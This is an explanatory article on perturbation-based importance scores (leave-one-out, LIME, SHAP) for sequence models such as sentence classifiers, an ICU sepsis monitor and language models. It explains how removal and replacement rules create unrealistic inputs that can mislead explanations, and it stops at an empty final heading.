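# Perturbation-Based Explanations and Unrealistic Inputs in Sequence Models

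## Sequence models, importance scores and realistic inputs

A perturbation-based explanation scores the parts of a machine-learning model's input by changing them and measuring how the output changes. Each part's score, called its importance score, applies to one particular prediction. The method needs no access to the model's internal workings, so anyone who can run the model can use it. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counts 26 published methods that remove parts of the input, including LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used.

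Changing part of a sequence can produce an unrealistic input. Removing a word may leave a sentence nobody would write, and overwriting an hour of a patient's heart rate may produce a physiologically impossible record. The model still returns an output for these inputs, and the explanation is based on that output. Sequences are especially prone to this problem because each item depends so heavily on its neighbours.

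### Three sequence models

A sequence model takes an ordered series of items as input, such as words, measurements or observations. The kind of output varies considerably between models.

A sentence classifier is a simple sequence model. It takes one sequence, such as a sentence from a film review, and returns one number, such as the probability that the review is positive.

The second case is a monitor in an intensive care unit. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues, 2026) compares models that estimate the probability that a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within the next six hours. The data are hourly and cover 40 variables: eight vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, 26 laboratory values, and six facts such as age. A 48-hour window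 is therefore a table of 1,920 numbers. Many cells in the raw records are empty because doctors order laboratory tests only when they want them. The researchers filled each gap with the last measurement, or with the median from the training data if there was no earlier measurement, so the models only receive complete tables.

The third case is a language model that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt x and whatever it has written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

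p(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × p(y_3 | x, y_1, y_2) × …

A generative language model produces a series of outputs, and Nguyen points out in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) that each generated token is first an output and then an input. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" make an adjective likely, and "black" in the prompt determines which one. Either can explain "noir", depending on what the analyst is asking, so the analyst has to specify which output needs explaining and which items may receive a score. When Nguyen applied a gradient-based method to 120 factual questions and allowed every token to receive a score, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total and the question received 25%. Someone who wanted to know how the prompt shaped the answer would badly misread those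 scores.

### Leaving one item out

The plainest importance score is leave-one-out. Run the model on the full input x, run it again with item i gone, and subtract:

a_i = f(x) − f(x without i)

Suppose a classifier gives the four-word review "not a dull moment" a 0.92 probability of being positive. The probabilities below are invented.

| Word removed | What the classifier reads | Probability of "positive" | Score of the removed word |
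|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | not a dull moment | 0.92 | |
| not | a dull moment | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| a | not dull moment | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| dull | not a moment | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| moment | not a dull | 0.80 | 0.12 |

"Not" gets by far the highest score. "Dull" is an insult on its own, but it also scores as evidence for a positive review because "not" reverses its meaning here. In the second column, "a dull moment" is ordinary English with the opposite meaning, while "not a dull" is a fragment that no reviewer would submit. The scores for "not" and "moment" come from the same subtraction, but only the first compares the review with something a reviewer might write.

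Importance scores can also be negative. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words from film reviews and recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. In one review labelled negative, "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", the word "revelatory" scored −0.90, meaning the classifier gave the correct label a higher likelihood without it. They used such cases to find words that pushed the model toward the wrong label.

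The same subtraction works for the other two models once the analyst decides what counts as an item. For the monitor, an item could be one cell of the table, one hour across all variables, or one variable across all 48 hours. For a language model, the analyst usually keeps the generated text fixed, removes part of the context, and measures how the text's log-probability changes. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) covers this procedure under its other common name, occlusion, and applies it to single tokens or spans. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) use whole sentences of the prompt as items because they consider a single token ambiguous by itself.

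Leave-one-out needs only one extra run of the model per item, but it can miss the importance of redundant items. In "a wonderful, wonderful film", removing either "wonderful" leaves the other in place, so both may score close to zero even if the classifier relies on nothing else. Detecting this reliance requires removing several items together.

### Removing many items at once

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, deletes words at random. The original version, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), makes thousands of copies of the sentence, each missing a random selection of words, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from a string of ones and zeros recording which words each copy kept. Each word's coefficient is its score. Copies closer to the original get more weight in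 the fit. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. A cap on the number of words in the explanation keeps it readable. The scores can be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues used them to explain a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on the word "Posting" from the message headers. But Pham, Bui and colleagues estimate in *Double Trouble* (2021) that the average copy is missing half its words, which often causes large grammatical errors.

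Shapley values cover the combinations systematically. The idea comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Imagine revealing the items of the input one at a time, in some order, and crediting each item with the change in output when it appears. An item's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Write u(S) for the model's output when only the items in the set S are visible, and d for the number of items. Then

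φ_i = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the items in the set S come before item i. The second is the change that i makes when it joins S.

With two items there are only two orders, and each has a weight of one half. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model given the review "not bad" outputs 0.50 with no words visible, 0.40 with only "not", 0.10 with only "bad", and 0.70 with both. Adding "not" first changes the output by 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10, and adding it second changes the output by 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. "Bad" contributes −0.40 when first and 0.30 when second, which averages to −0.05. Leave-one-out would give 0.60 to "not" and 0.30 to "bad". The two methods disagree about whether "bad" helped or hurt, although both calculations are correct,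 because leave-one-out measures only what "bad" adds once "not" is there, while the Shapley value also counts its effect alone.

The two Shapley values sum to 0.20, which equals the difference between the full output and the output with nothing visible. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that among explanations that add up a score for each item, only Shapley values have both this summing property and two other reasonable ones. They named their version SHAP. They also showed that LIME's linear fit produces Shapley values if its weights follow a particular formula. Computing Shapley values exactly requires running the model on every subset of items. A 20-word sentence has about a million subsets, and a table of 1,920 cells has far too many to run, so practical software uses a sample.

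### What goes in the gap

The "not bad" example used outputs of 0.50 with no words visible and 0.10 with only "bad" visible, but most models cannot produce such outputs directly because they have no way to mark an item as unknown. The sepsis monitor, for example, cannot run unless it has all 1,920 numbers. Lundberg and Lee mention this problem in passing, and Covert and colleagues formalize it. A trained model is a function of complete inputs, but u(S) requires a function of partial inputs. Many such functions agree with the model when the input is complete, and the trained model does not determine which one to use.

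Removing part of an input requires a replacement rule, which specifies what to put where the removed part was. The rule may use nothing, a zero, a special mask token, an average, or a value sampled from data. A text classifier accepts shorter sentences, so a word can be deleted and the gap closed, but this is still a replacement rule and can leave a fragment such as "not a dull".

An importance score depends on the rule for choosing the replacement value. Suppose the monitor gives a patient a 0.62 risk of sepsis and the latest heart rate is 128 beats per minute. Replacing that reading with the training median, say 84, lowers the risk to 0.41, for a score of 0.21. Replacing it with the previous hour's reading of 125 lowers the risk to 0.60, for a score of 0.02. The first score measures how much it matters that this heart rate is high for a patient in intensive care, while the second measures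 how much it matters that it rose in the last hour. A chart that reports "heart rate: 0.21" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the replacement rule.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, make the stronger claim that calling a feature important makes sense only relative to the input that has something else in its place. They call that input a counterfactual, as many papers do, but the word has a second use in the same field. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use it for cases such as a bank that refused a loan to someone earning £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. Their counterfactual is a small change to the input that someone looks for because it changes the decision.

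Scoring starts with a change fixed by a rule and measures its effect on the output, whereas the loan case starts with a chosen outcome and searches for a change that produces it. "Altered input" is a clearer name for the first and "label-flipping counterfactual" for the second. One edit can be both, as when deleting "not" from "not a dull moment" yields a score of 0.84 and also flips the verdict. Li and colleagues went on from scoring single words to searching for the fewest words whose removal would change the model's decision. Realism matters for label-flipping counterfactuals too. Wachter and colleagues suggest changing income and career together, so that the result describes a life somebody could lead.

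### Which inputs can occur

An altered input is unrealistic relative to the data distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible input. The distribution's support is, roughly, the set of inputs that can occur. Papers often call an input inside or close to the support "on-manifold".

Researchers differ on which distribution to compare inputs against. Hase and colleagues call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it does not come from the distribution of the training data. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) instead uses the distribution of inputs a model receives in use, which it approximates with an evaluation set. Either way, researchers have only a sample and must estimate the distribution's boundaries from it. Text has no sharp boundary, because almost any string of words, including one with typos, could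 occur somewhere, so in practice researchers usually consider how unlikely a sequence is.

A single value can put an input outside the support. Examples are a heart rate of zero in a patient who is breathing normally an hour later, and a mask token that the classifier never saw in training. These errors are fairly easy to catch, since checking each item's range will find most of them.

Implausible combinations of values are harder to detect. A systolic blood pressure of 95 is unremarkable in intensive care, and a diastolic pressure of 100 also occurs, so a range check passes both. But no patient has both at once, because systolic pressure is the peak of each heartbeat and diastolic pressure is the trough. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeats examples from tabular data, such as retired children and people who finished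 high school before they were born. Such records appear when an analyst shuffles only one column. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) and *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) both illustrate this with two strongly correlated variables. The real data lie along the diagonal of a square, and shuffling spreads points into the empty corners, where the model must extrapolate. Those two works concern importance over a whole dataset, but Borgonovo and colleagues count SHAP among the methods with the same problem. Sequences allow more implausible combinations, because every hour constrains the next and every word constrains the sentence around it.

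*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* gives an example in which the second of two readings always equals the first multiplied by a constant δ. One model forecasts β·x₂, where β is a fixed number. Another forecasts β·x₂ + γ·(x₂ − δ·x₁). On any input that can occur, the term in brackets is zero, so the two forecasts are identical. Yet KernelSHAP, a common way of computing SHAP values, gave the first reading a score of 0.00 under the first model and 0.20 under the second. The difference in scores comes entirely from pairs of readings that never occur. To rule this out, the paper requires that models receive the same scores if they agree everywhere on the support, the set of inputs that can occur.

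One could argue against that condition, because the second formula does contain x₁ and the model really would respond to an impossible pair. Hase and colleagues, who object to OOD inputs on other grounds, grant that a given trained model's output clearly changed because someone replaced part of the input. The 0.20 is therefore a correct measurement of something, but this leaves open what an importance score means if the altered input behind it could not occur.

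## How removing part of a sequence makes an unrealistic one

An altered input can be unrealistic because its grammar is broken, its items are in the wrong positions, a trend stops short, or two variables that normally move together no longer do. Which of these happens depends mostly on the replacement rule, and the rules for text differ from those for measurements.

### Gaps in text

Deleting a word and closing the gap is the simplest rule. Every remaining token is real, but the grammar often breaks and every later word moves forward one place. The shift matters because transformers, the networks behind most current language models, use each token's position as part of the input. Deletion can also require splitting the text into tokens again, which may produce different tokens. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids deletion for both reasons.

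To remove a token from a text model's input, an analyst can set to zero either its embedding, which is the list of numbers the model converts it into, or its number in the vocabulary. In BERT, a language model from 2018, number zero is the padding token, a filler that normally appears only after the end of a short text. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) shows what padding can do in the middle of a sentence. The paper's classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with padding lowered the probability to 0.890, so leave-one-out would give the comma a score of 0.089. Kim and colleagues attribute such drops to neural networks' tendency to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Their example supports this, because replacing the same comma with the word "a" gave 0.977,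 which suggests that most of the drop probably came from the padding and not from losing the comma.

Other special tokens have a more suitable meaning. The unknown-word token stands for anything outside the model's vocabulary, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) uses it as the replacement in a mathematical analysis of LIME. The mask token marks a blank, and BERT learned it during its initial training, which consisted largely of predicting masked words.

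Researchers disagree about whether a mask is realistic. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) masks "green" in "He is a green hand" and describes the result as free of out-of-distribution artifacts. Kim and colleagues considered a mask obviously out-of-distribution, because a classifier never receives one during its training. Both views have some merit for BERT, because its initial training included masks but the later training that turned it into a classifier did not. The 2026 claim is harder to accept for generative language models, because most of them are trained to predict the next token and never receive a mask.

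Blocking attention hides a token without replacing it. In a transformer, each token draws information from other tokens according to attention weights. Hase and colleagues set the weights on the hidden token to zero and rescale the others to sum to 1. Unlike deletion, this keeps every remaining word in its original position. But it can leave words at positions 2 and 4 with nothing at position 3, and such gaps do not occur in ordinary training. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so someone who can only run the model cannot use it.

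### Testing the text rules

In 2021, Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove tokens: deleting them, setting their embeddings to zero, replacing them with mask tokens, blocking attention to them, and having a language model fill each blank with words that are likely given the rest of the sentence. They trained BERT and its variant RoBERTa with ten random seeds each on two tasks. In SNLI, the model decides whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In SST-2, it decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell.

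Mask tokens and blocked attention preserved accuracy best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best rule by up to 1.61 percentage points with BERT and 5.48 with RoBERTa. On SST-2, the margins were up to 2.42 and 4.72 points. With BERT on SST-2, zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens, and sampled words were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule. Hase and colleagues recommended mask tokens or blocked attention for any model with ordinary training.

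They reasoned that because all five rules hide the same tokens, a difference in accuracy must come from how unfamiliar the altered input is. They call accuracy a proxy for this unfamiliarity, but it can fail in both directions. An unfamiliar input can disturb a model without changing its answer. The verdict stayed positive with the padding in "great fun", so an accuracy test would show no harm, even though the comma's score was misleading.

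Accuracy can also fall on a realistic input. Suppose "wonderful" in "a wonderful film" is replaced with the sampled word "dull". "A dull film" is ordinary English and the classifier is right to call it negative, but this counts as an error because the original label was positive. Masking a word removes evidence for the label, whereas a sampled word can add evidence against it, so sampled words could do badly on this test even if every altered sentence were natural.

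The experiment also put sampled words at a disadvantage. For the other four rules, Hase and colleagues hid ten random sets of tokens per input and took the majority prediction. They used only one set for sampling because it was over ten times slower. On a two-way task, voting would raise accuracy from 70% to about 90% if the ten predictions were independent. Predictions for copies of the same sentence are not independent, so the real benefit was smaller, but it may account for part of the gap.

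Sampling was also at a disadvantage because BERT learned to fill blanks in mostly intact text. Kim and colleagues stopped one of their tests at 20% of tokens because too many blanks degrade BERT's guesses, while Hase and colleagues went up to 80%. The Hase comparison is reasonable evidence about the four fixed rules, at least for models like BERT, but weak evidence about sampling.

### Gaps in measurements

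Suppose a patient's heart rate readings over five hours are 96, 104, 112, 120 and 128, and an explanation method hides the fourth. The table shows what the model would receive under six rules for hiding it. The numbers are invented, including the average heart rate of 84 in the training data.

| Replacement rule | What the model receives | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 96, 104, 112, 128 | The last rise seems twice as fast |
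| Zero | 96, 104, 112, 0, 128 | The heart stops for an hour |
| Average | 96, 104, 112, 84, 128 | The rise breaks off and resumes |
| Last value carried forward | 96, 104, 112, 112, 128 | The rise stalls and then doubles |
| Blurring (mean of three readings) | 96, 104, 112, 120, 128 | Nothing changes |
| Random draw from other patients | 96, 104, 112, 71, 128 | The reading belongs to someone else |

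Deletion is not an option for the sepsis monitor, which needs all 48 hours.

Many datasets rescale each series to have an average of zero, which makes zero a more reasonable replacement for removed values because it is the series' average. But in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) doubt that even this value is neutral. They suspect that classifiers learn to associate particular values with particular classes, so filling a gap with zero could strengthen a prediction instead of weakening it. Image models have a similar problem. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that a network confidently assigned some supposedly blank images to a class.

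Replacing part of a sequence with ordinary-looking zeros can change more predictions than replacing it with values outside the range of the data, which Schlegel and Keim (2023) compare to an adversarial attack, meaning an input designed to fool the model. In *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, they tested networks that classify sensor recordings, using 16 rules to replace the stretches that an explanation method had scored highest. When the scores came from one gradient-based method, zeros changed 1,743 of 3,601 predictions on a dataset called FordA, while values below the range of the data changed 2,088. On a second dataset, FordB, zeros changed 3,425 of 3,636 predictions and the out-of-range values changed only 2,132. Schlegel and Keim suspect that the FordB network had learned to recognise one class by a narrow range of values and to put everything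 else in the other class.

### An average value in the wrong place

Explanations of models of events and patients often replace the removed part with averages. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) adapts SHAP to recurrent models, which read a sequence one step at a time, and uses it to explain a bank's fraud detector. It hides an event, such as a login, by setting all the event's features to their averages over the training data. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) applies the same method to intensive care, typically replacing hidden values with each variable's average across the sequence. The resulting event can be unrealistic in itself, since the average of a yes-or-no feature is a fraction that no real event has. Even when the average is an ordinary value, it may be very unlikely at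 that point in the sequence.

A small calculation shows how unlikely. Take a series in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise:

x_t = 0.9·x_(t−1) + ε_t

The noise ε_t has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the long run, the series has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.29. Suppose a point and both its neighbours equal 4, and the replacement rule sets the middle point to 0. Taken alone, 0 looks realistic because it is the most typical value of the series.

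The neighbours make it implausible. If the middle value is x, its own noise must have been x − 0.9·4, and the noise at the next step must have been 4 − 0.9·x. Large noise is unlikely, so the most likely x is the one that minimises the sum of the squares:

(x − 3.6)² + (4 − 0.9·x)²

The minimum is at x = 0.9·8/1.81 ≈ 3.98. Given its neighbours, the middle value follows a bell curve centred there with a standard deviation of 1/√1.81 ≈ 0.74, so 0 is more than five standard deviations away. A middle value of 0 requires a shock of −3.6 followed immediately by one of +4, whereas the original required two shocks of 0.4. The altered stretch is about 1.7 million times less likely than the original, although each value in it is unremarkable on its own.

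### Values from nearby and from elsewhere

Carrying the last value forward keeps this series plausible, because it puts a 4 between two 4s. But the value it replaces was also a 4, so the altered input is identical to the original and the point gets a score of zero however the model uses it.

When values are changing, carrying the last one forward erases the latest change. In the heart-rate table, the patient's heart rate stays at 112 and then jumps by 16 beats. How realistic this is depends on the data. The sepsis researchers had already filled missing laboratory values this way, so their training data contained many such repeats. A heart rate that stays at exactly 112 for twelve hours would be much stranger, especially if blood pressure kept falling. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, nevertheless carry values forward when testing explanations, because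 neighbouring measurements hold much of the same information, so removing a single one does not eliminate its effect.

Blurring replaces a value with an average of the readings around it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, adapted it from image explanations, where *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) lists it alongside averages and random noise. One version is a moving average over W steps on each side:

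μ_t = (x_(t−W) + … + x_t + … + x_(t+W)) / (2W + 1)

A second version gives nearer readings more weight, and a third uses only current and past readings, for forecasts where the future is unknown. The rule smooths out local changes, such as a sudden rise in blood pressure, but keeps the general level, in order to measure how important those changes are.

The moving average includes the hidden value, so some of the original information remains. For example, averaging over one step on each side shrinks the spike in the series 80, 80, 140, 80, 80 from 140 to 100. On a steady rise, the average equals the hidden reading, so blurring changed nothing in the table. A low score under this rule may therefore mean only that the blur barely altered the input. Over a longer stretch, the blurred values also lack the small fluctuations of real measurements.

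Random draws have the opposite weakness, because they ignore the surrounding values. Tonekaboni and colleagues tested two versions, one that draws from a uniform distribution and one that draws from the values the variable takes in the data. The second always produces a value that occurs in the data, but that value may not fit the ones around it. In the worked series, only about 13% of such draws would land within two standard deviations of 3.98.

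Trends make the mismatch worse, since a value from the start of a rising series looks out of place near the end. Tonekaboni and colleagues attribute noisy scores to this in a simulation with trending series, where the correct label changed as soon as one variable spiked. Random draws still found the spikes very well, scoring 0.89 with uniform draws and 0.93 with draws from real values on a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1. Unrealistic inputs do not necessarily make an explanation inaccurate, particularly when the model depends on something as obvious as a spike.

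Links between variables are a more serious concern in medicine. Heart rate and blood pressure normally change together, and Tonekaboni and colleagues note that uncorrelated changes can signal instability. Drawing a new heart rate while leaving blood pressure alone creates such a change. A good monitor might then raise its estimate of risk, and the score would reflect a warning sign created by the replacement rule.

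### Later steps and multiple gaps

The order of a sequence lets damage spread beyond the gap. A recurrent model keeps a running summary of everything it has read, called the hidden state, and updates it at each step. A very simple version is

h_t = 0.8·h_(t−1) + x_t

Replacing a 4 with a 0 lowers the hidden state by 4 at that step, by 3.2 at the next, and still by 1.3 five steps after the replacement. Real networks use more complicated updates, but one altered step still changes every later hidden state. The model then combines real measurements with a hidden state that may not arise from any real sequence. In a transformer, the change spreads through attention instead, reaching every other token in BERT and every later token in a generative language model.

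Bento and colleagues considered three ways to handle the hidden state. An analyst can freeze it and alter only the latest event, which keeps that state realistic but attributes nothing to earlier events. The analyst can instead alter the hidden state as a single block, which gives the past one combined score but doesn't show which events mattered. They chose the third way, altering events throughout the sequence and letting the model recompute its hidden states. When their detector flagged fraud, the latest event contributed only 41% of the score on average. To measure what earlier events contributed, they had to run the detector on many histories in which averages replaced real events.

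Shapley values and LIME hide many items at once, which makes the altered sequence even less realistic. Suppose all the surrounding values in the worked series are 4. Setting two adjacent points to 0 is about as unlikely as setting one, because the series still drops and recovers only once. If the two points are not adjacent, it must drop and recover twice, and the altered series is nearly three trillion times less likely than the original. Scattered gaps therefore make a series much less likely than a single block of the same size does, and random removal mostly produces scattered gaps.

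LIME's copies lose about half their words on average because the standard software chooses at random how many to remove. For a text with d distinct words, it picks a number from 1 to d, with every number equally likely, and removes that many distinct words (Mardaoui and Garreau, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, 2020). It removes every occurrence of a chosen word, so if "good" occurs ten times, removing it leaves ten gaps.

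LIME's lower weights for heavily altered copies only partly offset this, because they fall gradually. If a copy has lost s of the d words, its weight is

exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²) )

With the default setting of ν = 0.25, a copy missing half its words gets half the weight of an intact one, and a copy missing 80% gets about 9% of that weight. For a long text, the copies are missing roughly 30% of their distinct words on weighted average, so LIME's scores depend heavily on the model's response to badly broken text.

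Hiding one value at a time would limit this damage but does not guarantee a useful explanation. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, applied 14 explanation methods to a model that predicts circulatory failure within 12 hours. Each patient's record had 231 variables measured every five minutes for a week, or 465,696 values. Methods that altered one value at a time produced score maps that looked like random noise, which Yadav and Subbian attribute to the loss of continuity over time. They judged the maps by eye for two patients and did not measure how unrealistic the altered records were. Redundancy could also explain the noise, because each reading is usually very close to the ones just before and after it.

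## Why scores from unrealistic inputs can mislead

If an altered input could not occur, the importance score based on it depends partly on model behaviour that may never show up in use. So two models that behave identically on every real case can get opposite explanations.

### Two models that agree on every possible input

Suppose two sensors on a patient always give the same reading, so x₂ = x₁ in every record, and the readings are scaled to average zero. Two monitors compute

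f₁ = x₂

f₃ = x₂ + 10·(x₂ − x₁)

The bracket is zero in every record that can occur, so the monitors agree on all such records. For example, when both sensors read 2, both monitors return 2. Shapley values also require outputs with one or both readings hidden, and these outputs depend on the rule for replacing hidden readings.

| Visible readings | f₁, zeros for hidden readings | f₃, zeros for hidden readings | Either monitor, conditional replacement |
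|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 0 | −20 | 2 |
| x₂ only | 2 | 22 | 2 |
| both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ | 0 and 2 | −20 and 22 | 1 and 1 |

When zeros replace the hidden inputs, revealing x₁ first changes f₃ from 0 to −20, and revealing it second changes f₃ from 22 to 2. The change is −20 in both cases, so the Shapley value of x₁ is −20. This makes x₁ look like strong evidence against a high output, although no patient's result has ever depended on the term that produces this score.

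Conditional replacement fills in a hidden reading with a value that is likely given the visible one. Here that value can only be 2, so the two monitors get the same scores. But x₁ then gets half the credit under f₁, even though f₁ does not use it.

Another replacement rule would not solve this. A third monitor, g = x₁, also agrees with the other two on every possible record. An explanation that depends only on possible records must therefore give f₁ and g the same scores. If it also gives zero to any reading that a model ignores, x₁ must get zero because f₁ ignores it, and x₂ must get zero because g ignores it. The scores then cannot add up to the output of 2. When inputs are perfectly redundant, no explanation can depend only on possible records, give ignored readings zero, and also have scores that add up to the output. Sequences often come close to this case because neighbouring measurements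 tend to be nearly redundant.

### Time-series methods on models like these

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, the source of the earlier KernelSHAP scores of 0.00 and 0.20, also tests other methods on similar models. It sets two conditions. Models that agree on the support must get equal scores, and an input must score zero if it adds no information about the output once all the other inputs are known.

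To test the second condition, the paper adds random noise to the link between two readings:

x₂ = δ·x₁ + ε

It then compares f₁ = β·x₂ with f₂ = β·x₂ + γ·x₁. The earlier reading x₁ should score zero under f₁, because it affects the output only through x₂, and more than zero under f₂. The third model, f₃, is β·x₂ + γ·(x₂ − δ·x₁) from above, applied to noiseless data, where x₁ should again score zero. The table gives the scores for x₁. ShapTime is another adaptation of SHAP to time series, and TS-MULE adapts LIME.

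| Method | f₁ (should be zero) | f₂ (should be above zero) | f₃ (should be zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Saliency, SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, temporal integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

All eight methods fail on f₃. The last four use gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. They fail even at real data points, because the gradient for x₁ measures the effect of changing x₁ while x₂ stays fixed, which never happens in real records. FIT and WinIT, which use conditional replacement, gave x₁ a score of 0.00 under all three models. They avoided the error on f₃ but missed the real dependence on x₁ in f₂.

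The f₃ result is solid, but other parts of the paper are weaker. It counts TS-MULE's score of 0.01 under f₁ as an error but the same score from Crabbé and van der Schaar's method under f₂ as a correct detection. Its proof sketch says that SHAP credits x₁ under f₁ even when hidden values come from random draws. KernelSHAP's score of 0.00 contradicts this, and is expected because a model that never uses x₁ returns the same output whatever value replaces it. Under the second condition, x₂ should score zero too, because each reading determines the other in the noiseless data, yet the paper's diagram shows x₂ driving the forecast.

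### Replacements that create the anomaly

A score can mislead even when the model responds sensibly to an unrealistic input. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) built a case where the right explanation was known. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features each. In a normal record, every feature is a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of records that are outliers, the first five features follow the opposite value. A detector trained on this data was 100% accurate, and a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the five highest scores.

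When the values of hidden features were drawn at random, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when there was almost no noise, and two thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Joining parts of different records created new outliers, and the detector responded to them. The mismatched heart rate and blood pressure described earlier pose the same problem.

Conditional replacement made far fewer errors. But Frye and colleagues wrote the formula that generated the data, so they could sample the hidden features from the exact distribution. An analyst working with hospital records would have to estimate that distribution.

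### Responses that training did not settle

The outlier detector at least had a reasonable response to strange records. A neural network's output on an unfamiliar input may be close to arbitrary. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a BERT classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the only word leaves a lone mask token, so every word's score is

f(word) − f(MASK)

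The classifier's training data contain no masks, so f(MASK) depends largely on the random seed and the model prior. The seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training data, and the prior is the set of tendencies built in by the designer's choices. In an invented example, two training runs differ only in their seed, and both give "pleasant" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If f(MASK) is 0.50 in one run and 0.90 in the other, the word scores 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second, even though the two classifiers may agree about every word in the dictionary.

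Hase and colleagues call such scores socially misaligned, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg. An explanation is socially misaligned when it communicates a different kind of information than people expect. People expect an importance score to reflect how the model learned to interpret evidence, not to depend on a random seed.

Hooker and colleagues made a different, more common complaint about deletion tests. They argued that when a model does worse on an altered input, nobody can tell whether the missing information or the shift away from the training distribution caused the drop. Hase and colleagues reply that this question makes no sense for a single trained model, because training on such inputs would have produced a different model. In their own objection, they accept the measurement and dispute only how people interpret it.

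The lone mask is an extreme case because none of the original input remains. If one word in twenty is masked, the classifier still receives mostly familiar text, and the seed should matter less. But LIME and Shapley values also use copies with most of the words hidden, which are much closer to the extreme case.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds a similar concern into its definition of faithfulness. Scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. Ordinary perturbation-based explanations don't meet this definition, no matter how accurately they measure the model's response.

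### Confident answers to nonsense

Text models can stay confident after almost all of the input is removed. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. In one example, a question-answering model received a paragraph saying that John Jacob Astor IV had given Tesla money for a lighting system and that Tesla had spent the money on his Colorado Springs experiments. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to the single word "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

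Reduced questions in this task averaged 2.27 words. Crowd workers scored 80.58 out of 100 on the original questions and 31.72 on the reduced ones. They also found the reduced questions hardly more sensible than questions with words removed at random.

Unrealistic inputs are a problem for any method that removes many words, because high confidence on a fragment does not mean that the remaining words carried the evidence. Importance scores also changed abruptly as words were removed. In a question about which company had won free advertisement in a contest, removing the lowest-scoring word moved "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

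These models predate BERT, so the results are little evidence of how current models respond to fragments. But *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) still describes perturbation tests as unreliable for large language models, partly because altered inputs can cause unwarranted behaviour. It also raises a newer problem, which is that a large language model may have learned the answer in training, so its output can stay the same after the relevant passage is removed. The low score for that passage would then be accurate, even though a reader might expect the passage to matter.

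### Hiding a bias from an explanation

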